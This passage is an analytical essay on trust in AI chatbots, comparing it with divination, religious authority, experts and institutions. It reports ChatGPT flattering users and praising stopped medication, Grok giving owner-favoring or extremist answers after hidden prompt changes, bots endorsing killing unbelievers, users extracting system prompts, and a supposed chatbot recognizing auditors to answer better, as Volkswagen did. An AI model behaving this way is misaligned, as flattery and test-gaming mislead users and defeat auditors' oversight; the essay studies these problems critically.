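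Sperber's explanation begins with listeners' sensible expectation that a speaker will tell them things worth the effort of understanding. They interpret what they hear accordingly. If they trust the speaker and the words are difficult, they expect a bigger reward for the extra effort. For example, a girl called Lucie hears her teacher say that cucumbers are 95 percent water. This makes no sense to her, because water is a liquid and cucumbers are solid. She believes it anyway, and takes the difficulty as a sign that it deserves some thought. Children couldn't learn much science if they didn't do this.

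Interpreting someone charitably because we trust them goes wrong when we then use the interpretation to justify the trust. A reader who admires a philosopher meets a sentence she can't follow. Either he wrote badly, or the thought was too deep to put simply. Because she admires him, she picks the second explanation, and then admires him more. Fortune-telling works similarly. In Sperber's example, a fortune-teller sees a tall man, a bird and loved ones suffering. The client is amazed, because everyone fell ill after the holiday dinner and the man who sold them the turkey was very tall. The effect can keep growing across a population, since each admirer gives the others another reason to assume that what they admire must have merit.

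Buekens and Boudry, who examine defenses of Lacan, suggest that readers who have spent weeks on a difficult text don't give up because they would have to accept that the weeks were wasted, and people hate accepting losses.

Sperber applies his account to religious mysteries. Lucie's parents also tell her that God is everywhere, and she will never fully understand this, as theologians themselves say. Believers take the mystery as a sign of the belief's importance. The difficulty isn't evidence for or against the belief, because an infinite God and a confused idea would both be hard to understand.

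Chatbots, unlike Lacan, mostly write clearly, and Nguyen worried that clarity can make people stop asking questions. But how chatbots reach their answers is obscure, and this is the obscurity that matters to the anthropologist Webb Keane and the law professor Scott Shapiro. Their *Deus ex machina* (2023) compares chatbots with divination, which they say people around the world have used to get answers from gods by reading entrails, casting lots or watching birds. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, people use divination for troubling moral or political questions but not for ordinary farming ones. People there don't try to explain how it works, and Keane and Shapiro think this is part of its power.

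They see two main similarities between trust in AI and trust in religious authority. Even the engineers can't fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer, so the answer seems to come from something beyond people. The chatbot also gives a single answer with complete confidence. In the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), Keane stresses that anyone who feels that AI surpasses humans is at risk, not only believers or the gullible.

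"Godbots" are programs that speak as Krishna or Jesus, or that promise to solve moral dilemmas. Some Krishna bots have already told users that it was fine to kill unbelievers, and a swindler could easily build one that asks for money. Cicero had the same worry about diviners.

Part of the comparison is out of date. In 2023 Keane and Shapiro complained that bots offered no links and never discussed alternatives. Many chatbots now cite web pages, show some of their reasoning and list arguments on both sides, which is roughly what the two asked for. The workings are still opaque, but so are a cardiologist's, and few people treat cardiologists as religious authorities. Keane and Shapiro say little about the largest difference, which is that a good chatbot's answers are connected to the facts on many subjects, whereas whether a chicken dies has nothing to do with whether the neighbor is a witch.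 The comparison is therefore better as a warning about users than as a description of AI.

Divination hides the part people play in it, since diviners interpreted the signs. Language models can hide it too, because they learn from what people wrote. Keane's example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which over a million people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. The number sounds authoritative, but he says the players were overwhelmingly men under 35 who liked computer games. A user who gets moral advice from one person can ask what shaped that person's views, which is much harder to do with a million anonymous gamers.

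Some users seem to treat the opacity as depth, like the clinicians who saw a program contradict known medical facts and decided that it must know something they didn't. Mathematicians who read the obscure AI manuscripts that OpenAI released knew enough to suspect that the writing was at fault, and one called some of them garbage. Laypeople often don't know enough to do so, and they may give a scientific-sounding source more credit than a mystical one. PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* describes a study of 10,195 people in 24 countries, who found the same sort of meaningless statement more credible when they thought a scientist, rather than a spiritual guru, had written it.

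### What a congregation adds

People usually learn a religion from others who practice it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that learners look for signs of sincerity that would be hard to fake. A monk who gives up marriage and property, for example, is probably not pretending. A chatbot that recommends fasting can't offer this kind of evidence, because it doesn't eat and gives up nothing by following its own advice.

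This may be why robots make poor preachers. In 2023 Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published three studies of robot preachers. The first took place in a Buddhist temple in Japan that had introduced one, the second in a Taoist temple where visitors were randomly assigned to hear a robot or a human, and the third online. People found the robots less credible than human preachers and were less committed to the religion after hearing them. The online study suggested that this was partly because people doubted the machines had minds.

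Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that someone is sincere, but not that he is right, since people have died for beliefs that contradict each other. Listeners are better protected when accepting a belief would require a sacrifice from them. Mercier (2017) argues that people are much less gullible than most scholars think, and that they are especially unlikely to accept beliefs that would lead them to make sacrifices. If so, a user will be fairly careful when a chatbot tells her to sell her house. She has much less reason to be careful about what it tells her about the Kaiser, since being wrong about him will never harm her.

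A congregation can also correct its members. A man who believes God has chosen him to rule the world will probably hear objections from his priest, his wife and other churchgoers. If he tells a chatbot when he is alone, nobody else is there to object, and a sycophantic chatbot may agree with him. RAND, an American research institute, has gathered 43 reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots. These cases are evidence that the danger is real, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because we don't know how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

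Communities can make errors worse, too. Polanyi retells an explorer's story about two men who went to gather honey. One found four trees full of it and the other found only one. When a lion killed the man who had found four, a soothsayer announced that his jealous friend had turned into the lion. The friend denied it, but he confessed after the poison ordeal went against him. Like everybody he knew, he accepted that oracles were reliable and that deaths like this had a culprit.

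Someone alone with a chatbot avoids that kind of pressure, though her neighbors may have got the same wrong answer from the same model.

### Do believers trust AI?

Participants in the Global Dialogues surveys trusted chatbots more than faith leaders, but evidence from the United States suggests that AI is not simply replacing religion.

The polling company Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025, and 30 percent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Barna worked on the research with Gloo, a publicly traded technology company that sells an AI platform to religious organizations. Gloo announced the result in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives, New Research Reveals* in February 2026, at a Christian media convention it was sponsoring. In May, Barna released more figures from the same survey in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual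 Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). The February column below uses Christianity Daily's report of Gloo's release.

| Share who agree that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's | February 2026 release | May 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 30% | 30% |
| Practicing Christians | 34% | 34% |
| Non-practicing Christians | 29% | Not given |
| Non-Christians | 27% | Not given |
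| Generation Z | 39% | 39% |
| Millennials | 40% | 44% |

Neither release explains why the figure for millennials changed. Gloo has an interest in hearing that Christians are open to AI, but that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The wording is a bigger problem, because an atheist who thinks pastors and chatbots are equally useless on spiritual matters could agree that one is as trustworthy as the other. So the 27 percent of non-Christians who agreed may not trust AI's spiritual advice. The 34 percent of practicing Christians who agreed are a more informative group, since most of them presumably think well of pastors.

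In the May release, 48 percent of practicing Christians said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with only 12 percent of pastors. Yet 83 percent of practicing Christians worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, and 72 percent worried about it replacing pastors. These answers are reasonably consistent if people want AI as a study aid but not as a priest.

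In 2025, Zheng and colleagues ran two preregistered studies, with 695 American participants in total, on how often people sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who called themselves more religious did so more often, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.27. The correlations were slightly stronger for how often people prayed and attended services, at 0.31 and 0.33, which means that religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation between people in seeking this advice. After controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics, people who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of religious practice scored, on average, 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale of how often they sought moral advice from AI.

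The best explanation in the data for why religious people ask AI for moral advice more often is that they ask everyone more often. Zheng and colleagues measured how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. When they modeled several explanations together, this habit accounted for about 72 percent of the link between religiosity and asking AI in the first study and 45 percent in the second. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for a little over 20 percent in each. General deference to authority, a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike, and a belief that moral questions have objective answers made no reliable additional contribution.

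The finding about AI's authority is weaker than the paper suggests. In the second study, the link between being more religious and seeing AI as a greater moral authority was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for demographics. The finding about asking everyone may be partly an artifact, since prayer, advice-seeking and chatbot use were all rated on the same scale from "never" to "once a day or more", and some people tend to pick higher numbers. The studies also can't show that religion causes any of these patterns. Nearly 60 percent of participants were Christian and only eight were Muslim, so the studies provide little evidence about Islam.

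Still, they count against the idea that AI mainly appeals to people who have lost their religion. They also fit the findings on robot preachers better than it first seems, because someone can dislike a robot preaching and still ask an AI whether she should lend her brother money.

### Belief, obedience and meaning

Religious authorities often ask people to do things as well as believe them. A Jew who keeps kosher may avoid shellfish because God commanded it, without any theory about why. Many believers would say that obeying a rule only after working out its purpose misses the point. Most chatbot users, by contrast, want a recipe or an answer, which they can ignore without guilt. The users who asked Claude's permission for routine decisions are an exception, though some were role-playing.

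Many people also look to religion for meaning, which is mostly not a matter of information; mourners don't usually learn anything new at a funeral. AI may be able to provide some of this meaning without being an authority on anything. Entrekin (2025), in *AI-mediated mystical experiences*, argues that talking to a chatbot can bring about a genuine mystical experience in much the way guided meditation can. If so, it hardly matters whether the chatbot is well informed. But a problem arises if the user concludes from her experience that the chatbot is right about God or her marriage.

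A few people have treated AI as divine or expected it to become so. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". He closed it a few years later and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. Organized worship of AI seems to be rare, but religious language about it is much more common. A 2026 essay published by the Social Science Research Council argues that this language helps Silicon Valley's powerful by making their position look like part of the natural order and by drawing attention away from the mines, cooling systems and undersea cables that AI needs.

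Religious leaders have themselves objected to treating AI as a divine authority. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Vatican cautioned in 2025 against putting artifacts in the place of God. In January 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned against relying on AI as an "oracle". His tradition has long distinguished oracles from legitimate authority. The chapter of Deuteronomy that says how to recognize a false prophet also bans divination.

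### Would any failure change your mind?

Trust in AI resembles faith in an oracle to the extent that no failure would reduce it. The resemblance depends on how the user would respond to a wrong answer, so the same test applies whether they use a chatbot for chemistry or tarot.

Suppose a user is 90 percent sure that her chatbot is right 95 percent of the time on some subject, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is right only 60 percent of the time. She then checks one answer, chosen at random, and it is wrong. A wrong answer is eight times as likely if the lower accuracy rate is the true one, so she should now be only about 53 percent sure of the higher rate. If she decides that she must have worded the question badly and stays at 90 percent, she is treating the chatbot a little like benge, the Zande poison oracle. She can avoid this by rewording the question, asking it again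 along with twenty others, and counting all the results.

She can make this easier by deciding beforehand what would count as a failure. Before asking about a medicine, for example, she could decide to trust the chatbot less if her pharmacist says the dose is wrong. If she waits until the pharmacist has said so, it is very tempting to excuse the chatbot by deciding that the question was ambiguous.

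Many religious people would pass this test for human authorities. Churchgoers leave when a pastor lies to them. The preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in October 1844, and many of his followers left the movement when that didn't happen. Others decided that the date was right but the event had happened in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Faith in God is different, since many believers don't hold it as a prediction that could fail. They can defend that by saying what sort of being God is, but there is no similar defense for believing a commercial product no matter what it gets wrong.

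A user can be willing to change her mind and still never do so. If she asks only about the causes of wars and the right way to live, she may go for years without seeing a clear mistake, however many the chatbot makes. Her trust will then be as protected from evidence of error as a Zande's trust in benge, the poison oracle, even though she has never made excuses for the chatbot.

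## How does this differ from trust in experts and institutions?

A patient seldom has to catch her doctor's mistakes alone. Examiners tested him before he could practice, a pharmacist may question his prescriptions, and if he harms her she can sue him or complain to the board that licenses him. She benefits from these checks even if she has never thought about them. Someone who gets medical advice from a chatbot has fewer people protecting her from its mistakes.

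### What stands behind a doctor, a court or a science

In many countries nobody can sue a judge over a bad ruling. Court procedure protects people instead, because the judge has to hear both sides and usually has to give reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Courts also exist partly to end disputes, so people have some reason to accept a verdict they think is wrong. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot's explanation of what caused the First World War, because nobody needs the chatbot to settle the question.

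Science depends more on rivalry. Chemists can build their reputations by correcting another chemist's mistaken result, and a chemist who fakes a result may lose her career. When Goldman's layperson looks at an expert's credentials and motives, she is relying on arrangements like these to have exposed mistakes and deterred fraud.

People mostly judge machines by using them. Lack and colleagues contrast this with trust in clinicians, which rests on training, experience and a body of medical knowledge. Judging by use works well for a washing machine, since anyone can see whether the clothes come out clean, but it works badly for a chatbot on subjects where users can't tell whether its answers are right.

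| What supports trust in people | Does an AI system have it? | Could people supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and a license | It has test scores, but usually no license that a regulator could withdraw | Yes, for particular tasks; regulators already approve some medical AI |
| Criticism from peers | Researchers publish its failures, but few users read them | Yes, if outsiders get enough access |
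| Liability | The system has nothing to lose, though its company does | Partly; courts are still working out when the company must pay |
| Rival bodies | Companies compete, but their models share many errors | Partly, if people keep other sources going |
| Someone to blame | Not the system itself | Only the people around it |

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes some of the missing pieces: AI systems with demonstrable competence, honest behavior and falsifiable claims, along with technical records of where information came from. Engineers could build much of this without anyone deciding whether an AI system is a moral agent. The last row of the table is harder, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters.

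### Does science need someone to blame?

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the difference between depending on AI and trusting experts and institutions matters a great deal, even for scientists, who understand AI better than most of its users.

Her argument starts with the fact that modern research takes many people, such as Hardwig's 99 physicists, none of whom can check everything. Scientists therefore have to trust each other and not merely rely on each other, since a colleague who invents data has betrayed them. But they also train each other, review each other's papers and keep records so that another expert can go back over the work, so their trust isn't blind.

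Instruments are part of the same network. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but the people who built it do, and she can trust them to have built it properly.

Koskinen thinks many AI systems break this network because nobody is in the position of the microscope's builders. She follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling such systems essentially opaque, because their calculations are too fast and complex for any human, including their developers, to follow everything that matters. She concludes that no one can take "full, informed responsibility" for what the system does.

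She gives the example of a colorful printed patch that researchers designed in 2018. When they put it in a photograph, programs that identify objects reported a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if her program called a seagull a toaster, but she might not notice a subtler mistake, and she doesn't know what kinds to look for.

Koskinen answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that science accepts a claim because of evidence that others can examine, not because of what went on in somebody's head. A chemist often can't say where an idea came from, but she has to publish evidence for it, and that evidence needn't resemble the thinking that led her there. When an AI system's output is itself the evidence, there may be nothing separate to publish. A second program can produce an explanation of the output, but the explanation may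 not describe what the first program did.

Another reply treats the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. This is close to the "hybrid" that Ferrario and colleagues describe. Koskinen asks whether the scientist has to monitor the AI system. If she does, she can't do it properly, because she doesn't know how the system works. If she doesn't, her colleagues have to accept claims whose justification neither she nor they can see.

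Koskinen grants in a footnote that her argument doesn't apply when an AI system only suggests an idea and people then justify it some other way. So it doesn't apply to an AI-generated proof that is checked in Lean, but it does apply when astronomers publish totals from a program that classified ten thousand galaxies.

### The case of AlphaFold

Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that depending on opaque AI raises no new problem. His counterexample to the view that it does is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can follow how it arrives at each shape. Ortmann thinks scientists can rely on it anyway, so long as tests have shown it to be reliable for the purpose and trustworthy researchers ran those tests properly.

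AlphaFold2 went through an unusually good test. In 2020 the organizers of a blind contest asked teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so no program could look up the answers. AlphaFold2 did far better than its competitors. Researchers have since cited AlphaFold nearly 50,000 times, according to *Scientific slop*, an article on AI in genomics, and its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

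Ortmann still relies on accountable people, but to test the system rather than to design it. If the contest's organizers had leaked the answers to DeepMind, they would have betrayed every biologist who relied on the scores. So the disagreement is about whether some trustworthy person must understand how the system works, or whether it is enough that trustworthy people have measured how well it works. For proteins, measuring seems enough. If honest people had already compared the predictions with the real shapes, it is hard to see what a biologist would gain from a colleague who understood every calculation.

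Duede takes a position between the two. He agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks their grounds are new and can't be reduced to the grounds for trusting an instrument or an expert. Even if he is right, that reliance could be just as reasonable.

Koskinen's standard may also be stricter than any that science has met. Levy (2024) argues that some medical research involves so many specialists that often no one can be accountable for the whole of it. Koskinen could reply that a person was still accountable for each part, which isn't true of the part an AI system contributes.

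Koskinen's worry is stronger where no test exists. Protein shapes are close to ideal for testing, because there is only one kind of question and a laboratory can measure the answer. Nobody can run the kind of test Ortmann relies on for a chatbot's account of the First World War, and nobody has the understanding Koskinen asks for either. Koskinen also points out that scientists trust one another to make acceptable value judgments, such as how much evidence of harm is enough to call a drug unsafe. Testers could at least count how often a program misses a dangerous drug and how often it raises a false alarm. The many small choices about what a historical answer leaves out are much harder to test.

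### Can something be an authority if nobody can blame it?

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against Hauswald's proposal to count language models as epistemic authorities. One is that if they are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing speech without caring whether it is true, their output doesn't deserve the respect we give an authority. This doesn't settle much by itself, because a thermometer is usually right about the temperature without caring about it, so we still have to measure how often a model is right.

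Mizrahi's other argument is about accountability:

1. An authority worthy of epistemic respect must be able to take responsibility for what it says and be accountable for it.
2. Language models can't do either.
3. So they aren't authorities of that kind.

Few people would dispute the second premise at present. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses a similar point to argue that people only ever rely on AI rather than trust it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) goes further than Mizrahi, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

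That seems too strong. Suppose a company releases a translation program and then goes bankrupt, so nobody is accountable for the program any more. If it translated menus correctly last week, a tourist still has good grounds for believing its translation of a menu today. Mizrahi's first premise is easier to defend if "respect" means more than believing what a source says. We may owe an expert a hearing, or an apology for doubting her unfairly, and it would be odd to owe these to a program. But most users want to know whether to believe a chatbot, not what they owe it.

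Accountability gives people who rely on experts some evidence of how reliable those experts are. A surgeon who could lose her license has a reason to be careful, so her patient can infer that she probably has been, without checking her work. But this inference depends on somebody being able to catch her mistakes. A historian is unlikely to be penalized for overrating the importance of Russia's mobilization in causing the First World War, because that mistake is hard to prove. Accountability therefore does the least to make answers accurate when they are hardest to check, whether they come from a person or a machine.

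Historians are accountable mainly for their conduct. In 2000 an English judge found that the writer David Irving had deliberately misrepresented evidence about the Holocaust. The historian Richard Evans and his assistants had spent about two years comparing Irving's claims with the documents he cited. Neither they nor the judge needed a complete explanation of Nazi Germany to identify the misrepresentation. The finding also gave readers reason to distrust the rest of Irving's work, because someone who misrepresents documents to support one conclusion will probably do it again.

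Anybody can check a chatbot's footnotes in the same way, but it is less clear what a false footnote shows. It may reflect a bias that affects many other answers, or it may be a slip that the model wouldn't repeat if asked again.

### Can the developers take the blame instead?

If the system can't be accountable, perhaps the company that made it can. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) replies to Koskinen that developers can be epistemically responsible for an opaque system, and points out that scientists are never certain of their conclusions even when no AI is involved. This view prevents a company from escaping responsibility by building something it doesn't understand, as it could if responsibility required full understanding.

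Developers choose what the model learns from, which tests it must pass and when to release it, and they can be at fault in any of these choices.

Courts and tribunals have begun to decide who is liable when an AI system gives false information. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the false answer hadn't believed it.

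The cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that a company is more exposed to liability when its chatbot speaks for it about its prices than when it sells a general-purpose chatbot with a warning that the answers may be false. A doctor couldn't protect herself as easily by giving her patients the same warning.

Lawsuits also require a harm that somebody can trace. The airline's customer knew how much money he had lost. If ten million people came to hold a slightly distorted view of the First World War, none of them would have a loss to show in court.

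The wrong person can also get blamed. A doctor who signs off on hundreds of AI-written scan reports may take the blame for the one error she missed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when an automated system fails. According to AIhub, people like this doctor also correct many of the system's errors before anyone is hurt, and the system gets the credit for being reliable.

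Developers therefore fill part of the gap. They can be held accountable for testing a model poorly, hiding its faults, or changing it to favor somebody. But they can't vouch for a particular answer the way a doctor vouches for a diagnosis, because usually nobody at the company has read it.

### One company can change every answer

The people who can answer for an AI system also control it. Scientists noticed this when AlphaFold's developer at first limited access to the next version and released its code only after researchers pressed for it. According to *Scientific slop*, they objected because corporate ownership threatened their ability to reproduce results, not because they minded leaving the work to a machine.

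To change the advice doctors give about a drug, someone would have to persuade or bully many thousands of them, and some would refuse and tell a reporter. A company can change what its chatbot tells everyone by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. It can also retrain the model, which takes longer. Companies usually don't tell users about either change.

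In 2025 this went wrong in public at least three times, once with ChatGPT and twice with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The table lists the reasons the companies gave.

| Episode | What changed | Who noticed | How fast the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI retrained the model in a way that made it flatter users | Users, who posted examples; some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before release | OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days and needed about one more to finish |
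| Grok, May 2025 | Someone at xAI added an unauthorized instruction to give a particular response on a political topic | Users who asked about other things, such as baseball, and got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa | Within about a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | New instructions told it not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering | Users who saw it praise Hitler | xAI switched off its replies after about 16 hours |

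OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT more flattering when it started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Within days, ChatGPT was congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Some testers had rightly had doubts, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy.

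The episodes with Grok are worse in one respect, because many people use it to settle disputes. Henderson notes in *There is no oracle* that users of X, Musk's social network, regularly ask "Grok, is this true?" to fact-check people they disagree with. After the South Africa episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, have someone review every change to it and monitor the answers around the clock, but less than two months later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

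Companies fixed all three quickly, which is somewhat reassuring. Medical institutions can be much slower. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the early 1980s that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but many doctors took about a decade to change how they treated ulcers. A company that learns of a mistake like that can correct it for all its users at once.

But these changes were easy to spot, because Grok brought up South Africa in an answer about baseball. If the instruction had only changed which sources Grok cited on South African politics, most people who saw the answers would have had no reason to suspect anything. Something like this had already happened in February 2025, when Grok's instructions included a line to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found out by getting Grok to reveal its instructions. xAI blamed an employee and removed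 the line.

An AI system may favor its owner's views even when the owner hasn't asked for this. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The company explained that the model identified itself as an xAI product and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align its answers with the company's views. xAI then changed the model's instructions to stop this.

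Participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them, which makes little sense when a user asks a chatbot about the owner of the company that made it.

### When a government wants different answers

Governments can put pressure on the same few companies. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued a memo on how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts and may end a contract if a company refuses to fix a violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased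 LLM rules*. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

The order is still in force, and agencies are turning it into contract terms. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on October 23 that the Defense Department had sent its buyers guidance on the order. The guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to written notice that a model's output seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase. The budget office's memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

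A government can reasonably want accurate software, and hardly anyone would object to a model that admits uncertainty, but someone has to decide which answers are neutral. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that the administration's March 2026 policy framework warns against "coercing AI providers to alter content based on ideological agendas", while the order treats efforts to reduce bias as an ideology to remove. Smith is a critic of the administration, but the tension is easy to see in the documents. A contractor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to provide answers that officials will consider neutral, whichever party appoints them.

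Formally, the order covers only what the government buys. It could also affect what everyone else reads if companies don't keep separate versions for the government, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. The Vanguard USA says the first practical test will be the Pentagon contracts with the new language.

Some officials have directly targeted what chatbots tell the public. In July 2025 Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from several AI companies because chatbots had ranked Trump badly when asked to compare recent presidents on antisemitism. China goes much further. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users would be worse off with a smooth answer that left the massacre out, because a refusal at least lets them know that something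 is missing.

Governments have always pressured newspapers, universities and courts, often successfully. But when an official calls a newspaper's editor, the editor knows about it, and her staff may too. If a company changes its AI model to please an official, only a few employees may know.

### Do the new checks test whether answers are true?

Several checks on AI companies are on the way, and most are about danger rather than truth.

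Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Like the related laws in California and New York, it seems to address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon. An auditor could probably approve a developer without testing how its model answers questions about history.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could be very useful for catching a hidden instruction like Grok's, since they might see a change before the public does. But the pledges came out of an argument about how fast AI should advance, and neither company seems to have promised that the evaluators would measure whether ordinary answers are true.

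The federal government's own reviews have a similar focus. A June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* describes the purpose as finding cybersecurity risks. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29, at an event where the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. The companies agreed to internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Nothing made public so far suggests the auditor will score answers for accuracy.

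Of these checks, only the purchasing rules mention truthfulness, and they rely mainly on paperwork and complaints. A vendor may have to hand over documentation and provide a way to report bad answers, and officials can ask about its evaluations. A company that resells another company's model may have to disclose any system prompts and filters it has added, which could expose an instruction like the ones xAI gave Grok. But the company would disclose them to the government, not necessarily to users. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, notes that agencies should avoid requiring companies to disclose sensitive technical details such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

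So the government runs the one official check on truthfulness while also pressing for different answers. A body independent of both the companies and the White House would be a better judge, and it could use the many accuracy tests that researchers and companies already have. No law requires a developer to pass such a test before offering a chatbot to the public.

A public scorekeeper would have its own problems. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on using AI against misinformation, describes a circle in which the checker needs a reliable procedure to know which claims are false, but needs to know which claims are false to tell whether the procedure is reliable. Deferring to expert consensus helps with facts such as the shape of DNA, but experts agree least on the questions people argue about. The paper recommends relying on many human intermediaries, such as journalists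 and teachers, who criticize one another, with AI as only one source among them. Its argument is a good reason not to let any single body or model decide what counts as true, but a weaker objection to publishing scores on questions that have settled answers.

### Institutions fail too

It is fairer to compare real chatbots with real institutions than with ideal ones. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because accounting software called Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing. Some went to prison. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone could show otherwise, which was very hard for people with no access to the software. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems.

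In the Post Office Horizon scandal, almost everything that is supposed to support trust was in place. There were professional judges, appeals, a public body with managers who could be blamed, and engineers who knew that Horizon had bugs. Koskinen's network of accountable people existed but still failed for years, and Parliament did not clear most of the victims until 2024.

The shopkeepers told the truth and people in authority didn't believe them. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes how it can affect people whose language or experience others systematically discount. It argues that a trustworthy source must be both competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. Many people have had a doctor who didn't listen. A chatbot will at least answer at any hour, in many languages, and let someone describe her symptoms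 for as long as she likes.

Software can also discount people. Smith describes an algorithm used across American hospitals that assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick White patients. It used a patient's predicted cost to measure how sick she was, but hospitals had been spending less on Black patients with the same needs.

Researchers discovered this by comparing the algorithm's scores with the health of thousands of patients. A person's judgments are much harder to test this way. Suppose a judge grants bail to 52 percent of defendants from one group and 50 percent from another, in cases that are otherwise alike. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small, a researcher would need nearly 10,000 cases from each group. No judge hears that many comparable cases. An AI system could evaluate all of them in a night, and the researcher could give it the same case twice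 with only the defendant's name changed.

An auditor can test a chatbot only if the company allows it, and her results are useful only if she tests the version people use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. A chatbot company could similarly recognize an auditor's account and give it better answers. The auditor would have to ask her questions as an ordinary customer, and ask them again each time the model changed.

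## Does dependence weaken the ability to notice errors?

An auditor can recognize a wrong answer only if she, or someone she can ask, knows the subject. People mostly learn a subject by working on it, and they may do less of that once a machine does the work better. Trust in an AI system could therefore start out warranted and then undermine itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trust in a source stays warranted only while somebody would notice if it began to fail.
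2. Noticing takes skill, and people keep that skill by practicing.
3. People who trust a source practice less, because it does the work for them.
4. So the more people trust the source, the fewer of them can tell whether they still should.

Experiments can show whether people practice less and whether they then get worse. The claim that trust is warranted only if somebody could notice a failure is philosophical, and it seems right. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 70 percent and nobody could tell, people would trust it as much as before, so their trust would no longer depend on how reliable it was. But someone other than the user could notice the failure. Hardwig's patient could never catch her cardiologist's mistakes, but her trust can still be warranted if his colleagues would catch them.

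The argument also depends on the assumption that noticing a mistake takes the same skill as doing the work, which is often false. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map still notices when her satnav brings her to the wrong town. A computer could still check a Lean proof if every mathematician had quit. The worry is most serious where people can catch a wrong answer only by knowing how to reach the right one. A historian who has read hundreds of telegrams from July 1914 may notice when a chatbot misreads one, but her students may miss the error if they have relied on a chatbot to read theirs.

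### Taking the AI away

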